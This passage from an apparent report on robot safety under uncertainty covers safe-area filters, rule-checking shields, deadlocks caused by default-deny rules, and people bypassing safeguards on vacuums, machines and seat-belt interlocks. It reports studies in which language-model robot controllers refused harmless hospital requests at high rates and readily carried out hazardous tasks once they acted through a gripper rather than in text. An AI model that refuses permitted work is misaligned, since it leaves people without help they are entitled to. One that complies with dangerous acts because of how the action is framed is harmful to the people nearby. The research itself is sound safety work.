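3. A safety filter changes the robot's planned movement just enough to keep it inside the safe area.

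CORE's safe area contains only what the model has listed as safe, minus anything it has listed as unsafe, so the ground is default-deny. The robot may not drive into an unrecognized heap, even if the model hasn't listed it as unsafe, because the heap is not floor. But CORE adds a buffer around the heap only if the model writes a rule for the surrounding area. Without such a rule, it treats a crouching child as an obstacle and keeps no buffer.

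The researchers tested CORE on a Spot robot in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. In 15 of the 30 trials, the robot's instructions would have taken it somewhere unsafe, and in the other 15 they were harmless. CORE handled 13 trials in each group correctly. A filter that only avoided physical obstacles allowed all the harmless trips and prevented none of the unsafe ones.

In one of the four failures, the model wrote an overly cautious rule that blocked a safe path. In the other three, the software misidentified something or put a boundary in the wrong place. The filter in the third stage caused none of them. A mathematical proof that a robot stays inside its boundary therefore doesn't rule out failures caused by a wrong boundary.

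CORE's model took about 4.1 seconds to assess an image, which matters around people because a robot moving at half a metre per second covers 2 metres in that time. In simulation, some failures happened because the correct rule arrived too late. CORE also counts a patch of floor as safe if at least half of the readings there are classified as safe. By the hallway formula, a threshold of one half is right only when a needless stop is as bad as a missed hazard. That threshold may be reasonable for wet floors, but it is far too lenient for a child.

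### Stopping with a full cup

The safest way for a robot to stop also depends on what it is carrying. The water-carrying arm that Tsai and colleagues cite needed 0.14 seconds longer to stop without spilling, according to the first version of *Emergency Stopping for Liquid-manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026). A revised version has fuller and somewhat different results.

The arm carried an 8-centimetre-wide cylinder of water and made emergency stops at two points in a looping movement. The software models the water as a swinging pendulum and, 20 times a second, recalculates the quickest stop that should keep the tilt within 5 degrees. The comparison method also limited jerk but ignored the water. With the water 10 centimetres deep, the revised results are:

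| | Stopping time | Greatest tilt |
|---|---|---|
| First point, ignoring the water | 0.72 s | 21.3° |
| First point, allowing for the water | 0.98 s | 5.3° |
| Second point, ignoring the water | 0.69 s | 8.3° |
| Second point, allowing for the water | 0.70 s | 5.0° |

The gentler stop took 0.26 seconds longer at the first point, nearly twice the difference that the earlier figures suggest, and practically no longer at the second. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 42 centimetres in 0.26 seconds. A robot may therefore need about 40 centimetres more separation from a possible person with a full cup than with an empty one. In a hallway, the extra distance can determine whether the robot may pass.

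The method also needs a reasonable description of the load. When Hynninen and Kyrki deliberately made the model's pendulum 50 percent too long, the arm braked too hard and the water tilted by 7.7 degrees. When the pendulum was 50 percent too short, the water tilted by only 3.9 degrees, but the stop took 1.07 seconds. The model suits simple containers filled nearly to the brim, and the researchers say ordinary mugs are harder. A home robot could therefore fail to recognize either the obstacle in front of it or the load it is carrying.

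### Unfinished tasks that end safely

Tsai and colleagues count a refusal to continue as a *safe noncompletion* only if the robot also reaches a stable state in which it harms nobody. A robot that cannot get a hot drink past the heap can steady the cup, put it down away from people or ask for help. If someone gives it a new task, it has to secure the drink first.

OSMA-Bench's collision-free success rate counts a trip as a failure if the robot does not reach the goal, whether it stopped next to the baby or bumped into her. Safe failures could be among the 17 slow trips that ended without contact, but not among the 5 with contact. A benchmark for robots meant to work around children should report safe failures and collisions separately, and also check whether the robot stopped in somebody's way.

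### When recognition is the thing that failed

The most serious objection to graded caution is that it depends on recognition, which has already failed when an obstacle is unidentified. A robot can give a baby more room than a box only if it can tell them apart. Confident mistakes are even worse, because the robot does not treat the obstacle as unrecognized. A small child curled up under a blanket may look like a cushion, which is in the benchmark's lowest tier, and a robot that made this mistake would drive past the child at 29 centimetres.

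To choose a tier of caution, the robot has to determine whether an obstacle might be alive, but seldom exactly what it is. Size, warmth or movement can help when the exact class is unclear. For example, a small, flat object that has stayed at room temperature all afternoon is unlikely to be a child.

A stronger reply is to start every unfamiliar object in the top tier and move it down only on positive evidence that it is lifeless. If the label starts switching between "bag" and "dog", the robot moves the object back up. Whatever the tier, a filter like the one on the four-legged robot keeps a minimum distance from everything the scanner detects. The four-legged robot's filter kept working when the robot's position estimate jumped by more than 100 metres, because it used only the current scan. A similar filter would stop the household robot from driving into the child under the blanket, though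 it would not give the child the clearance meant for a person.

Tsai and colleagues recommend that when another look does not settle a doubt, the robot choose an action that is safe under every remaining possibility or put the task off. Their example is a desk lamp whose cord may be caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot recognizes both objects, but moving the lamp could pull the pitcher off the table. A robot that used tiers based on single objects would miss this danger even with perfect recognition.

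These replies defend graded caution for most objects on a floor, because a robot can identify most bags and boxes well enough to treat them with less caution. They help little with the few objects the robot is still unsure about after a second look. It must still treat those with the most caution, so in a narrow hallway it has to turn back or ask someone. The replies also don't fully solve the problem of the cushion, because a confident wrong label counts as positive evidence. The robot should therefore require more than one camera's classification before it passes close to anything child-sized.

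## Rule checkers and language models that block what they cannot verify

A robot can be certain that an object is a toaster and still not know whether it is hot. Suppose a household robot's owner has given it the rule "never touch the toaster unless it is cool", and someone asks it to move the toaster. The robot's *rule checker*, often called a *shield* in research, tests each proposed action against written safety rules and blocks violations. If the checker also blocks any action it cannot confirm is allowed, it may stop the robot from moving a toaster that is already cool.

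### The toaster rule in temporal logic

A computer needs a more exact version of the rule than the English sentence. Researchers often use *linear temporal logic*, which Pnueli introduced for computer programs in 1977. It divides time into steps and describes each step with statements such as *touch* (the robot is touching the toaster), *cool* (the toaster is cool) and *moved* (the toaster is on the other counter). A few symbols combine them:

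- ¬A means that A is not true.
- A → B means that if A is true, B is true as well.
- G A means that A is true now and at every later step.
- F A means that A is true now or at some later step.
- A W B means that A stays true until B becomes true, or forever if B never does.

The rule is G(touch → cool), and the task is F moved.

The formula ¬touch W cool, another plausible translation, keeps the robot from touching the toaster only until the first cool reading. The robot could then grab the toaster the next morning while someone is making toast. With G, the condition applies every time.

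### True, false or unknown

Ordinary temporal logic has no truth value for a statement about a temperature that nobody has measured. Three-valued versions add one. In *3vLTL* (2023), a paper on a software tool for such logics, it means "unknown" or "unspecified". In *RobTL* (2022), which describes a logic for testing how well machines cope with disturbances, a comparison with a threshold is unknown if the threshold lies inside the estimate's confidence interval. If "cool" means below 40 °C and a robot's thermal sensor is accurate to within 5 °C, a reading of 30 °C makes "cool" true, 50 °C makes it false, and 38 °C leaves it unknown.

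A fact can also be unknown because a message is late, such as a smart plug's report that the toaster has switched off. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017) uses the third value for such gaps and makes no assumption about when messages arrive.

The toaster rule then has these values at each step:

| Is the toaster cool? | If the robot touches it | If the robot does not touch it |
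|---|---|---|
| True | Rule kept | Rule kept |
| False | Rule broken | Rule kept |
| Unknown | Unknown | Rule kept |

The checker must either permit or block the touch, even when the rule's value is unknown. If it treats an unknown "cool" as false, it blocks the touch, which makes the rule default-deny.

Counting unknown statements as false is the closed-world assumption again, and it is not always cautious. If the engineer had written the rule as G(touch → ¬hot), a checker with no reading would count "hot" as false and let the robot touch the toaster. The two rules mean the same to a person but have opposite defaults. It is safer to keep "unknown" as a separate value throughout the calculation and block the action if the whole rule comes out unknown.

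In *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, Ferrando and Malvone (2024) show both errors in one example. A simulated rover inspects barrels of nuclear waste while separate software, the monitor, checks its behaviour. The rover encounters gamma radiation and a cut in a barrel, but the monitor receives no information about either. A standard monitor treats anything unreported as false (the closed-world assumption), so it concludes that the rover broke a rule by returning to base without a radiation alarm, and that the rover examined the barrel and found no cut.

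To fix this, they give the monitor separate symbols for "known to be true" and "known to be false". If neither is present, the fact is unknown. They prove that whenever this monitor reaches a definite verdict, a monitor with complete information would reach the same one.

### Why the toaster never moves

Blocking every unknown protects the robot and the kitchen, but it can make the task impossible:

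1. The robot has not confirmed that the toaster is cool, so the checker blocks touching it.
2. The robot cannot move the toaster without touching it.
3. If no permitted action can confirm that the toaster is cool, the fact is still unknown at the next step.
4. The checker therefore blocks touching again, and so on at every later step.

F moved never becomes true. G(touch → cool) holds the whole time, because a robot that does nothing never breaks it.

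A default-deny rule deadlocks a task when every way of finishing it includes an action with an unconfirmed condition, and no sequence of permitted actions can confirm that condition. The deadlock occurs regardless of the toaster's actual temperature.

The deadlock can also come from a rule that is too broad. Suppose the owner forbids the robot to come within half a metre of a toaster that might be hot, but the robot's thermal sensor works only within 30 centimetres. The checker then stops the robot from taking the one reading that could show the toaster is cool and lift the restriction. This is freezing in the strict sense, because taking a reading from 30 centimetres away is safe.

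### What shields guarantee

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, developed shields for software that learns by trial and error. Engineers supply the safety rules and a rough model of how the surroundings can change. A program uses these to work out the situations in which the software can always avoid breaking a rule, whatever happens next. The shield then blocks any action that might lead out of those situations.

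This lets a shield act before a violation is close. In one of their examples, a water tank holds 100 litres, and its valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Up to 2 litres a second can flow in, so the shield won't let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Similarly, if a second rule forbids a household robot to put the toaster down on a wet surface, the robot should confirm that the other counter is dry before it picks up the toaster. Otherwise, it may be left holding the toaster with nowhere to put it.

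Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always leaves at least one permitted action. In the kitchen, that action could be standing still, so the proof does not show that the toaster will ever move.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, studied robots that cannot observe everything. Their shield tracks every situation the robot could be in, given what it has observed so far. At first the toaster may be hot or cool, so the shield blocks touching it, because touching a hot toaster would be a violation. If a thermal reading is below the threshold, the shield rules out "hot" and lifts the block.

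A shield built only to avoid bad situations can block every action. One remedy is to give the shield a goal as well, so that it blocks actions leading to a dead end from which the robot could no longer be sure of reaching that goal. If the robot keeps trying every permitted action, it will eventually finish the task. The proof of this sets no time limit, but a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps does.

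In their experiments, a learning program broke a safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes without a shield, and in none with one. In one test, the program had to reach a door while evading a faster robot, and it could use a "scan" action to reveal the whole area. At one point the shield blocked moves in two directions, and the program scanned instead. But a program that chose at random among the permitted actions reached the door only 8 percent of the time, so the shield did little to help it get there.

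The guarantee also depends on the model. If the guarantee covers only safety, the model must include everything that can happen, and extra possibilities don't weaken it. Guaranteeing that the robot finishes also requires a model that leaves out things that cannot happen. For example, if an engineer lists looking as a way to measure temperature but the robot has only an ordinary camera, the shield will treat the task as achievable, and the robot may keep looking at the toaster and never finish.

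Carr and colleagues' shield ignores how likely each situation is, so it blocks the robot whether the chance that the toaster is hot is one in a million or one in two. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead require the rule to hold with a chosen probability, even under the worst estimate consistent with the data. Suppose tests show that the toaster is cool 20 minutes after use with a probability between 97 and 99 percent. The shield would let the robot touch it if the owner required 95 percent, but not if the owner required 98. This resolves some deadlocks without a new reading, provided someone is willing to set the required probability.

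### Which repairs work

**Looking again** is usually the best repair because it settles the fact without changing the rule. The robot needs the right sensor and a rule that lets it get close enough to use it. A thermal camera can read a shiny toaster as cooler than it is, because polished metal gives off little infrared light. The robot could aim the camera at a painted or plastic part instead, though that part may be cooler than the metal.

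**Waiting** also works if the robot knows how long cooling takes. Suppose the toaster's surface never exceeds 90 °C, the room is at 20 °C, and the difference between them halves every ten minutes. After 20 minutes the difference has fallen from 70 degrees to 17.5, so the surface is at most 37.5 °C and counts as cool. These numbers are invented, but a manufacturer could measure the real ones. The robot must start timing when it has evidence that the toaster is off, and start again if somebody makes more toast.

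**A time limit** that lifts the block after ten minutes would make the rule default-permit, as it would for a waiting robotaxi, and the toaster may still be on. A time limit is more useful for ending the attempt. The robot reports that it could not confirm that the toaster was cool, leaves it where it is, and moves on to another job.

Ranking the rules does not resolve this deadlock. If safety ranks above the task, the robot leaves the toaster where it is, and if the task ranks higher, the safety rule no longer protects anything. Ranking helps when two safety rules conflict. For example, if a tea towel has fallen onto the toaster and begins to smoke, a rule against leaving cloth on a hot appliance should outrank the rule against touching the appliance. Tsai and colleagues list explicit priorities among possible safeguards for household robots, but they propose experiments rather than report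 any.

A user's override can give the robot new information or waive its rule, and the robot should record the two separately. "It's been off since breakfast" is evidence that the toaster is cool, at least until someone uses it again. "Move it anyway" suspends the rule but leaves the temperature unknown. Tsai and colleagues recommend keeping safety requirements separate from task requests and recording who may change each one. A guest could then ask the robot to move the toaster but could not waive the rule. If the owner waives it, the exception should cover only this toaster and this move.

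### Safety Chip and its assumption of perfect knowledge

Language models make it easier to give a robot rules in plain English. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, had a language model translate such rules into temporal logic and asked experts to check the formulas. A rule checker then tested each action that a second copy of the model proposed for the robot. If the checker blocked an action, the model received an explanation and tried again. In one run under ten rules, the checker stopped the model four times before the robot finished delivering a book to a shelf.

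The researchers tried this on 20 simulated household tasks with up to five rules each. The table gives results for the more realistic of their two sets of rules, which covered handling objects as well as moving between rooms:

| How the model received the rules | Runs that broke no rule | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 30% | 94% |
| As text in its instructions | 56% | 100% |
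| Through Safety Chip, formulas unchecked | 94% | 88% |
| Through Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 100% | 98% |

Mistranslated rules explain much of the gap between the last two rows, so expert checking made the robot both safer and more useful. Safety Chip's advantage over putting the rules in the model's instructions as plain text grew with the number of rules. On a real Spot robot, Safety Chip followed all the rules in every run, while the model with rules in its instructions did so in 75 percent of runs with fewer than five rules and in none with more than five.

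The experiments did not include a toaster of unknown temperature. Yang and colleagues assume that the checker is always told which statements are true, and in simulation this information came directly from the simulator. They also chose tasks that the robot could complete under the rules. In three extra tests where a rule contradicted the task, Safety Chip correctly gave up. The rules alone were enough to show that those tasks were impossible, but they cannot show this when the problem is a missing temperature reading.

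The explanations could also mislead the model if unknown conditions counted as false. The model would receive the explanation that the toaster "is not cool" and might wait for it to cool down, which achieves nothing if it is already cold. An explanation that the temperature is unconfirmed would encourage the model to take a reading.

### When the language model is the only check

A simpler design has no rule checker and relies on the language model to refuse dangerous requests. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested seven recent models on five hazardous tasks, including putting a screwdriver into a toaster and a can of compressed air on a burner. They kept the models the same and changed only how each one acted on the request. Refusals in simulation were:

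| What the model did | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Gave a user instructions in text | 73% |
| Wrote a plan in text as the robot's controller | 84% |
| Wrote code for the robot | 25% |
| Moved the gripper, using camera images | 19% |
| Moved the gripper, with a list of the objects as well | 18% |
| Moved the joints, using camera images | 19% |

Giving the models a list of the objects made no difference, so failure to recognize them can't explain the whole drop. The models refused the toaster request in 53 of 70 samples when they planned in text as the robot's controller, but never when they had the same list and controlled the gripper.

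The researchers then ran 864 trials on a real two-armed robot. Models that controlled the gripper refused 18 percent of requests overall and none of 120 toaster requests. The three models that controlled the joints refused 41 percent, compared with 31 percent in simulation. Part of the difference came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which refused half of its toaster trials because it could not verify that the toaster was "unplugged and cool".

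The model was right to refuse, since nobody should put a screwdriver into a toaster. But it refused because of an unverified fact, and it might have gone ahead if someone had assured it that the toaster was unplugged and cool. The same model did not refuse the same request when it controlled the gripper. If the joint-control trials were divided evenly, it had only about 17 attempts at this task, so the exact share means little. Still, the contrast suggests that the model's refusals are a poor substitute for a rule checker, which would apply the toaster rule the same way however the arm moved.

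A rule checker enforces only the rules it has. The toaster rule would not stop the robot from putting a screwdriver into a toaster that was cool but plugged in.

In another task, models sometimes treated an object as a person when they were unsure what it was. They were told to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. On the real robot, models refused in 70 of 118 trials. In 35 of the 69 refusals that came before the arm moved, the reason was that the doll might be a real infant. But GPT-6 Sol, a smaller OpenAI model, never refused and never recognized the doll as human-shaped, once describing it as a "white bag-like object". The same error with a real baby would have meant failing to recognize a person.

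Models also seldom refused a task after starting it. Only 12 of 214 safety refusals on the real robot came partway through, and in 11 of those the warning sign was already visible in the first image. A rule checker tests every action, so it can stop a robot that started out safely.

### Refusing harmless requests

All five of those tasks were dangerous, so they cannot show how often models refuse without good reason. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, measured this with 72 models controlling a simulated hospital robot. They used 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, and rewrote each as a similar but harmless instruction that would help a patient.

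On average, models carried out or otherwise went along with 54.4 percent of the harmful instructions and refused 11.9 percent of the harmless ones. At that rate, a robot given 20 harmless instructions a day would refuse two or three. Most models refused fewer than 10 percent of the harmless instructions, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash 46.3 percent and a small Llama model 57 percent. The newest models in the test date from April 2026, so current ones may behave differently.

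These figures count only explicit refusals, not unnecessary requests for human confirmation, which received a milder score. They therefore understate how often a patient would have to wait.

Across all 72 models, those that refused more harmful requests did not refuse noticeably more harmless ones. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, the safer versions tended to refuse more harmless requests too. Each family had only seven models, but the pattern suggests that developers can make a given design safer partly by making it refuse more requests of both kinds.

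A general reminder to behave responsibly was a crude remedy that gave the robot no condition to check. Nakao and Takemoto added one to the instructions of the 17 least safe models. Harmful responses fell only from 90.1 to 84.6 percent on average, while one medical model went from refusing 7 percent of harmless requests to refusing 96.3 percent.

### What happens when a robot cannot ask

Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, built a simulator called the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, in which a robot receives commands of uncertain risk. It can obey, refuse in one of four styles, ask a question or propose an alternative. They trained one agent in the ordinary way, one with a limit on harmful outcomes, and one whose software removed high-risk actions from its choices, much as a rule checker does. They trained a fourth in the ordinary way but did not let it ask questions or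 propose alternatives.

In the table, "harm" is the share of risky commands that the agent obeyed with a harmful result. The stress tests used unfamiliar users and less reliable information.

| Agent | Harm, familiar users | Refusals per episode | Harm, stress tests | Refusals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.7% | 14.2 | 9.9% | 27.9 |
| Limit on harm | 1.5% | 16.9 | 8.9% | 30.1 |
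| Risky actions removed | 1.3% | 15.6 | 8.3% | 31.2 |
| Ordinary, no questions or alternatives | 5.0% | 13.0 | 12.5% | 19.3 |

Both safer methods produced more refusals, and Kuzmenko and Shvai conclude that these methods make agents prone to overcaution. The evidence for overcaution is clearer with familiar users, where a score that falls with both missed and needless refusals dropped from 0.81 with ordinary training to 0.77 with a limit on harm, although harm also fell. In the stress tests, the score rose slightly for both methods, so many of the extra refusals were probably justified.

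Taking away questions and alternatives hurt performance far more. The agent refused less often but caused more harm, and its score fell to 0.46 with both sets of users. It was evidently refusing the wrong commands. A robot that can only touch the toaster or refuse has the same problem, because neither choice lets it learn anything about the temperature.

### When to ask, and how to refuse

A question costs somebody's attention, so the hallway robot's test for taking a second look also applies to asking. Let p now be the probability that the toaster is hot, H the harm of touching it if it is, D the cost of needlessly leaving it where it is, and Q the cost of a question. If the answer is reliable, asking is the cheapest choice when

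Q/H < p < 1 − Q/D.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for asking a question, 5 for refusing needlessly and 500 for touching a hot toaster. Asking then has the lowest expected penalty whenever the probability that the toaster is hot is between 0.002 and 0.8. At a probability of 0.02, the expected penalty is 10 for touching the toaster, 4.9 for refusing and 1 for asking. If everyone is asleep and the penalty for asking rises to 20, the robot should leave the toaster until morning.

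People may also wrongly call a hot toaster cool. If they do so one time in 20, asking at p = 0.02 adds another 0.5 to the expected loss, which is still much lower than the loss from refusing. A person who wants the toaster moved may be too quick to say yes, so "When did you last use it?" is a better question than "Is it cool?"

In Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulator, each question halves the typical error in the robot's estimate of the risk, so later questions help less. If the error starts at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the first question removes 0.2 and the third only 0.05. The researchers chose both the halving and the small penalty for each question, so their results do not show how many questions a real household would tolerate.

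The robot can ask less often by asking questions whose answers apply on more than one occasion. If it puts the toaster away after breakfast every day and asks each time, its owner will answer 365 questions a year. Asking once how long the toaster takes to cool would replace most of them, much as Waymo cut its cars' requests by marking a whole region as having a blackout. A smart plug could then signal when to start timing the cooling.

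Kuzmenko and Shvai asked 54 participants to rate a robot's responses in ten written scenes where somebody asks it to do something clearly risky, such as carrying a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot either obeyed, refused while expressing concern that someone might get hurt, or refused and offered a safer way to do the job. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average trust ratings were 2.84 for obedience, 6.11 for the concerned refusal and 6.20 for the refusal with an alternative. Participants rated the refusal with an alternative as the safest and the concerned refusal as the most empathic.

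The two refusals scored almost the same for trust, so offering a safer alternative added little trust. None of the scenes included a blunt "no", so the ratings don't measure how much an explanation helps. The participants were mostly young adults in Ukraine. More importantly, every request was plainly dangerous. Owners may be much less patient when a robot refuses a safe request, such as one involving a toaster that has been cold for a week.

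A robot can make a refusal useful by naming the missing fact and offering ways to settle it. It could explain that it can't tell whether the toaster is still hot, and offer to move it in 20 minutes, or right away if the owner knows nobody has used it since breakfast. The owner can then correct the robot's information without disputing the rule.

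## Safeguards that people switch off

An owner who has to tell a robot every morning that the toaster is cold may try to stop it asking. Some owners will abandon the robot. Others will disable the safeguard and keep using the robot, or leave the safeguard on and work around it, for instance by pushing the robot past a heap it refuses to pass. The person who makes this choice is often not the one who loses most by it.

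### Abandoning, disabling and working around

| Reaction | Danger from the robot | Help from the robot | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning the robot | Ends | Ends | People who depend on its help |
| Disabling the safeguard | Rises | Continues, often faster | Children, guests and others who had no say |
| Working around the safeguard | Rises briefly, or not at all | Continues, with extra work | People who cannot push or lift |

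A robot put away in a cupboard can't run into anyone. An owner who bought it for convenience goes back to carrying their own laundry. Someone who needs it to bring medication or pick things up off the floor loses far more, and may fall while trying to do the job alone. A count of injuries caused by robots would leave out such falls, so it would still show an improvement.

A robot with its safeguard switched off can still help people, but it is dangerous again. This can be worse than never having had the safeguard, because people who have learned that the robot stops for them take less care around it. Developers switch off safeguards as well as owners. Uber, for example, held back its car's emergency braking for a second because it feared false alarms.

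Pushing the robot past the heap of laundry is reasonable if the person pushing it has checked the heap first. Picking up the laundry is better, because it clears the way and leaves the safeguard on. Both take strength that a person who needs an assistive robot may not have. That person would also find it hard to manage without the robot, or to get out of its way after a relative has turned the safeguard off.

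### Robot vacuums on dark carpets

There appears to be no study that measures how often people switch off or abandon home, hospital or delivery robots for being too cautious. For *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk placed 70 robots in homes for six months and recorded why people refused or abandoned them. They describe such research as scarce. Most of the evidence comes from factories and cars, so applying it to home robots is an inference.

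Complaints about robot vacuums come closest to direct evidence. To avoid falling down stairs, many of these machines shine a light at the floor and check whether it reflects back. If it doesn't, the robot treats the spot as a drop and stays away. This is a default-deny rule, because floor counts as safe only if it reflects light. Black carpet reflects very little, so the robot treats it as a drop too, as an iRobot scientist explains in The Verge's *Need to trap a Roomba?* (2021).

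In the forum thread *Falling into a Black Carpet*, one owner plans to sell a nearly new vacuum and another has tried covering the sensors. Instructables' *Roomba Avoids Black Color Pattern on Rugs* is a guide to covering all four sensors with masking tape, with a reminder to block off any steps afterwards. A contributor to *Vacuum cliff sensor bypass*, a thread on the manufacturer Wyze's forum, used four pieces of duct tape and four of tinfoil.

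The tape makes the sensor register a floor everywhere, including at the top of the stairs. In *"Virtual Wall" as cliff sensor switch?*, one user describes a video in which a vacuum with taped sensors falls down stairs it had avoided before. Another found that the robot apparently also uses these sensors to detect when somebody has picked it up, so the tape may interfere with that too.

These posts can't show how common the practice is, since owners whose vacuums work seldom post about them. They do show how crude a bypass can be when the manufacturer offers no better option. One owner whose black-bordered rug cut the robot off from a whole room asked in *Cliff sensor confused by outlines on area rug* for a way to lower the sensor's sensitivity or disable it. A setting limited to that rug would have left the stairs protected. According to the iRobot scientist, the company's newer models no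 longer have the problem, but making the sensor reliable on dark floors at an acceptable price took years.

### What the German surveys counted

Factories provide larger numbers. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study for the German accident insurers, surveyed about 1,000 safety experts and investigated about 200 machines. Its best-known result is 37 percent, but accounts differ on what that figure measures.

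In the full German report, available from DGUV, 940 respondents estimated that workers had bypassed almost 37 percent of the protective devices on machines. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, divide this into 14 percent bypassed permanently and 23 percent temporarily. The survey question was about devices, but a DGUV press release applies the figure to machines, "at least 37%" of them. That would follow if every machine had the same number of devices, because a machine with only one of its three devices bypassed still counts as an affected machine.

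The sample of 200 machines helps explain why people bypass guards, but it can't confirm the estimate of how often they do it. Inspectors completed the detailed questionnaire only after they had found a bypassed device or someone had pointed one out, so every machine in the sample had one.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* describes a survey that its research institute, IFA, ran between 2020 and 2022. On average, the 839 respondents estimated that people had bypassed safeguards on 27.2 percent of machines, 17.2 percent temporarily and 10 percent permanently.

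The older survey's figure of 37 percent is for devices in metalworking companies, and the newer survey's 27 percent is for machines in all sectors, so the difference does not show that bypassing fell. For wood and metalworking alone, the newer estimate is 39.6 percent of machines. Still, 57 percent of respondents believed that bypassing had become less common over the previous ten years.

Both percentages are also estimates by people who work in or around factories, mostly safety professionals, rather than results from inspecting a random sample of machines. IFA recruited partly through trade fairs and social media, which may have attracted people especially interested in the problem. The harm is probably still considerable, since EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news summary of the survey, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to bypassed safeguards.

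### Why workers leave some guards alone

The newer survey also asked which safeguards people bypass:

| Safeguard | Respondents who reported frequent or permanent bypassing |
|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as doors that stop the machine when they open | 45.4% |
| Fixed guards, such as fences | 32.1% |
| Protective devices, such as light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure mats | 14.9% |

DGUV attributes the low figure in the last row to people generally finding these devices less of a hindrance. A worker has to open a guard door to clear a jam and may be unable to see the workpiece through it. A light curtain doesn't block the view and does nothing until someone reaches through it. The 2006 report also found that workers seldom bypassed laser scanners and light curtains. When its researchers asked about the benefits of bypassing a safeguard, about a quarter of answers named faster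 work and about as many named a better view of the work.

But door switches are also easier to fool. Many have a metal tongue on the door that slides into a switch on the frame. If a worker unscrews the tongue, or buys a spare, and leaves it in the switch, the machine registers the door as closed. According to the DGUV report, a bypass took about 12 minutes on average, and switch manufacturers privately confirmed that they sold far more tongues than switches. Laser scanners are less annoying and harder to trick, so the surveys can't separate the two explanations.

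People may bypass light curtains too. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes how four companies assessed the temptation to bypass their own guards. One rated the probability of bypassing as high for the light curtain on a wrapping machine, partly because it slowed the work. The tool's 72 possible incentives include one for false alarms and unnecessary restarts. None of the companies marked it for any task, though they often marked slower work. The factory evidence is therefore good on guards that get in the way of work but weak on false alarms.

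Workers probably put up with a factory scanner's strict rule because the floor is usually clear. In a cluttered hallway, the same scanner would probably be as unpopular as a guard door. People seem to object to how often a safeguard interrupts them, which depends on the surroundings as much as on the rule.

Sometimes workers have no real choice about bypassing a safeguard. According to the report's technical chapter, 60 of 100 machines in the 2006 sample whose safeguards had been bypassed in automatic mode lacked a safe way to do necessary manual work. An earlier chapter gives a lower share, 30 to 40 percent. DGUV considers a machine unsafe if a worker has to defeat its guard to do a task. The toaster rule has the same fault when the robot has no permitted way to check the temperature.

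### How a temporary bypass becomes permanent

In the 2006 sample, 69 percent of the bypasses workers made for a special job stayed in place when the machine went back to automatic operation, though nine in ten would have been quick to undo.

One reason is that people who work at a bypassed machine every day come to see less danger in it. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), inspectors rated the added danger at 4.23 on average, while the machines' operators rated it at 2.53. The DGUV report attributes the gap to workers repeatedly taking the risk without an accident and concluding that none will happen.

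A robot owner could easily learn the same lesson. Suppose one unidentified heap in a thousand is a person and the robot meets two heaps a day. If the owner disables the safeguard, there is a 94 percent chance that none of the heaps the robot meets in the first month is a person. An uneventful month will probably feel to the owner like proof that the setting is safe, though it is almost no evidence of that.

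A factory supervisor can intervene when workers bypass safeguards. In companies where managers tolerated bypassing, respondents to the newer survey estimated that 33 percent of machines were affected, compared with 22.9 percent elsewhere. They were also about twice as likely to report an accident caused by a bypass (36.8 against 17.9 percent). Companies that tolerate bypassing may be careless in other ways too, so tolerance may not explain the whole difference. Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, calls supervisors the best protection until every workplace has safeguards that are easy to use and hard to bypass. A home has no supervisor, and the person who would have to object to a bypass is usually the one who made it.

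### Groceries that counted as passengers

Some American cars of the 1970s treated an unidentified object as a person. From August 1973, NHTSA required all new 1974-model cars to have an interlock that prevented the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. *Buckling Up* (National Academies, 2004) explains that the interlock was meant to defeat two tricks drivers had used against earlier belt reminders: tucking a fastened belt behind the seat and knotting the belt.

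The car detected passengers with a weight sensor in the seat, which luggage or a bag of groceries could also trigger, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. The driver then had to buckle in the shopping before driving. In a sales letter from the time, now on NHTSA's website, the seller complains about having to buckle in a briefcase or a bowling ball and offers a $4.98 device to override the interlock. In some cars, drivers could simply unplug the interlock.

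Schlafly's newspaper column *auto seat belts* cites a study that found 41 percent of drivers of 1974 models had bypassed the seat-belt interlock. The figure is second-hand, and Schlafly fiercely opposed the rule and had bypassed an interlock too. But anger at the rule was widespread. Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reports that members of the House of Representatives, impressed by the volume of complaints, voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement. Later in 1974, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks and allowed drivers and dealers to remove the ones already installed.

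Besides the false alarms set off by groceries, drivers disliked the buzzer, the system's faults and being forced to wear a belt at all. Still, the interlock shows that drivers can disconnect a safeguard and that it can also lose its legal backing. After it did, new cars no longer had to provide its protection, even to people who had been content to buckle up.

### Lane warnings and speed alerts

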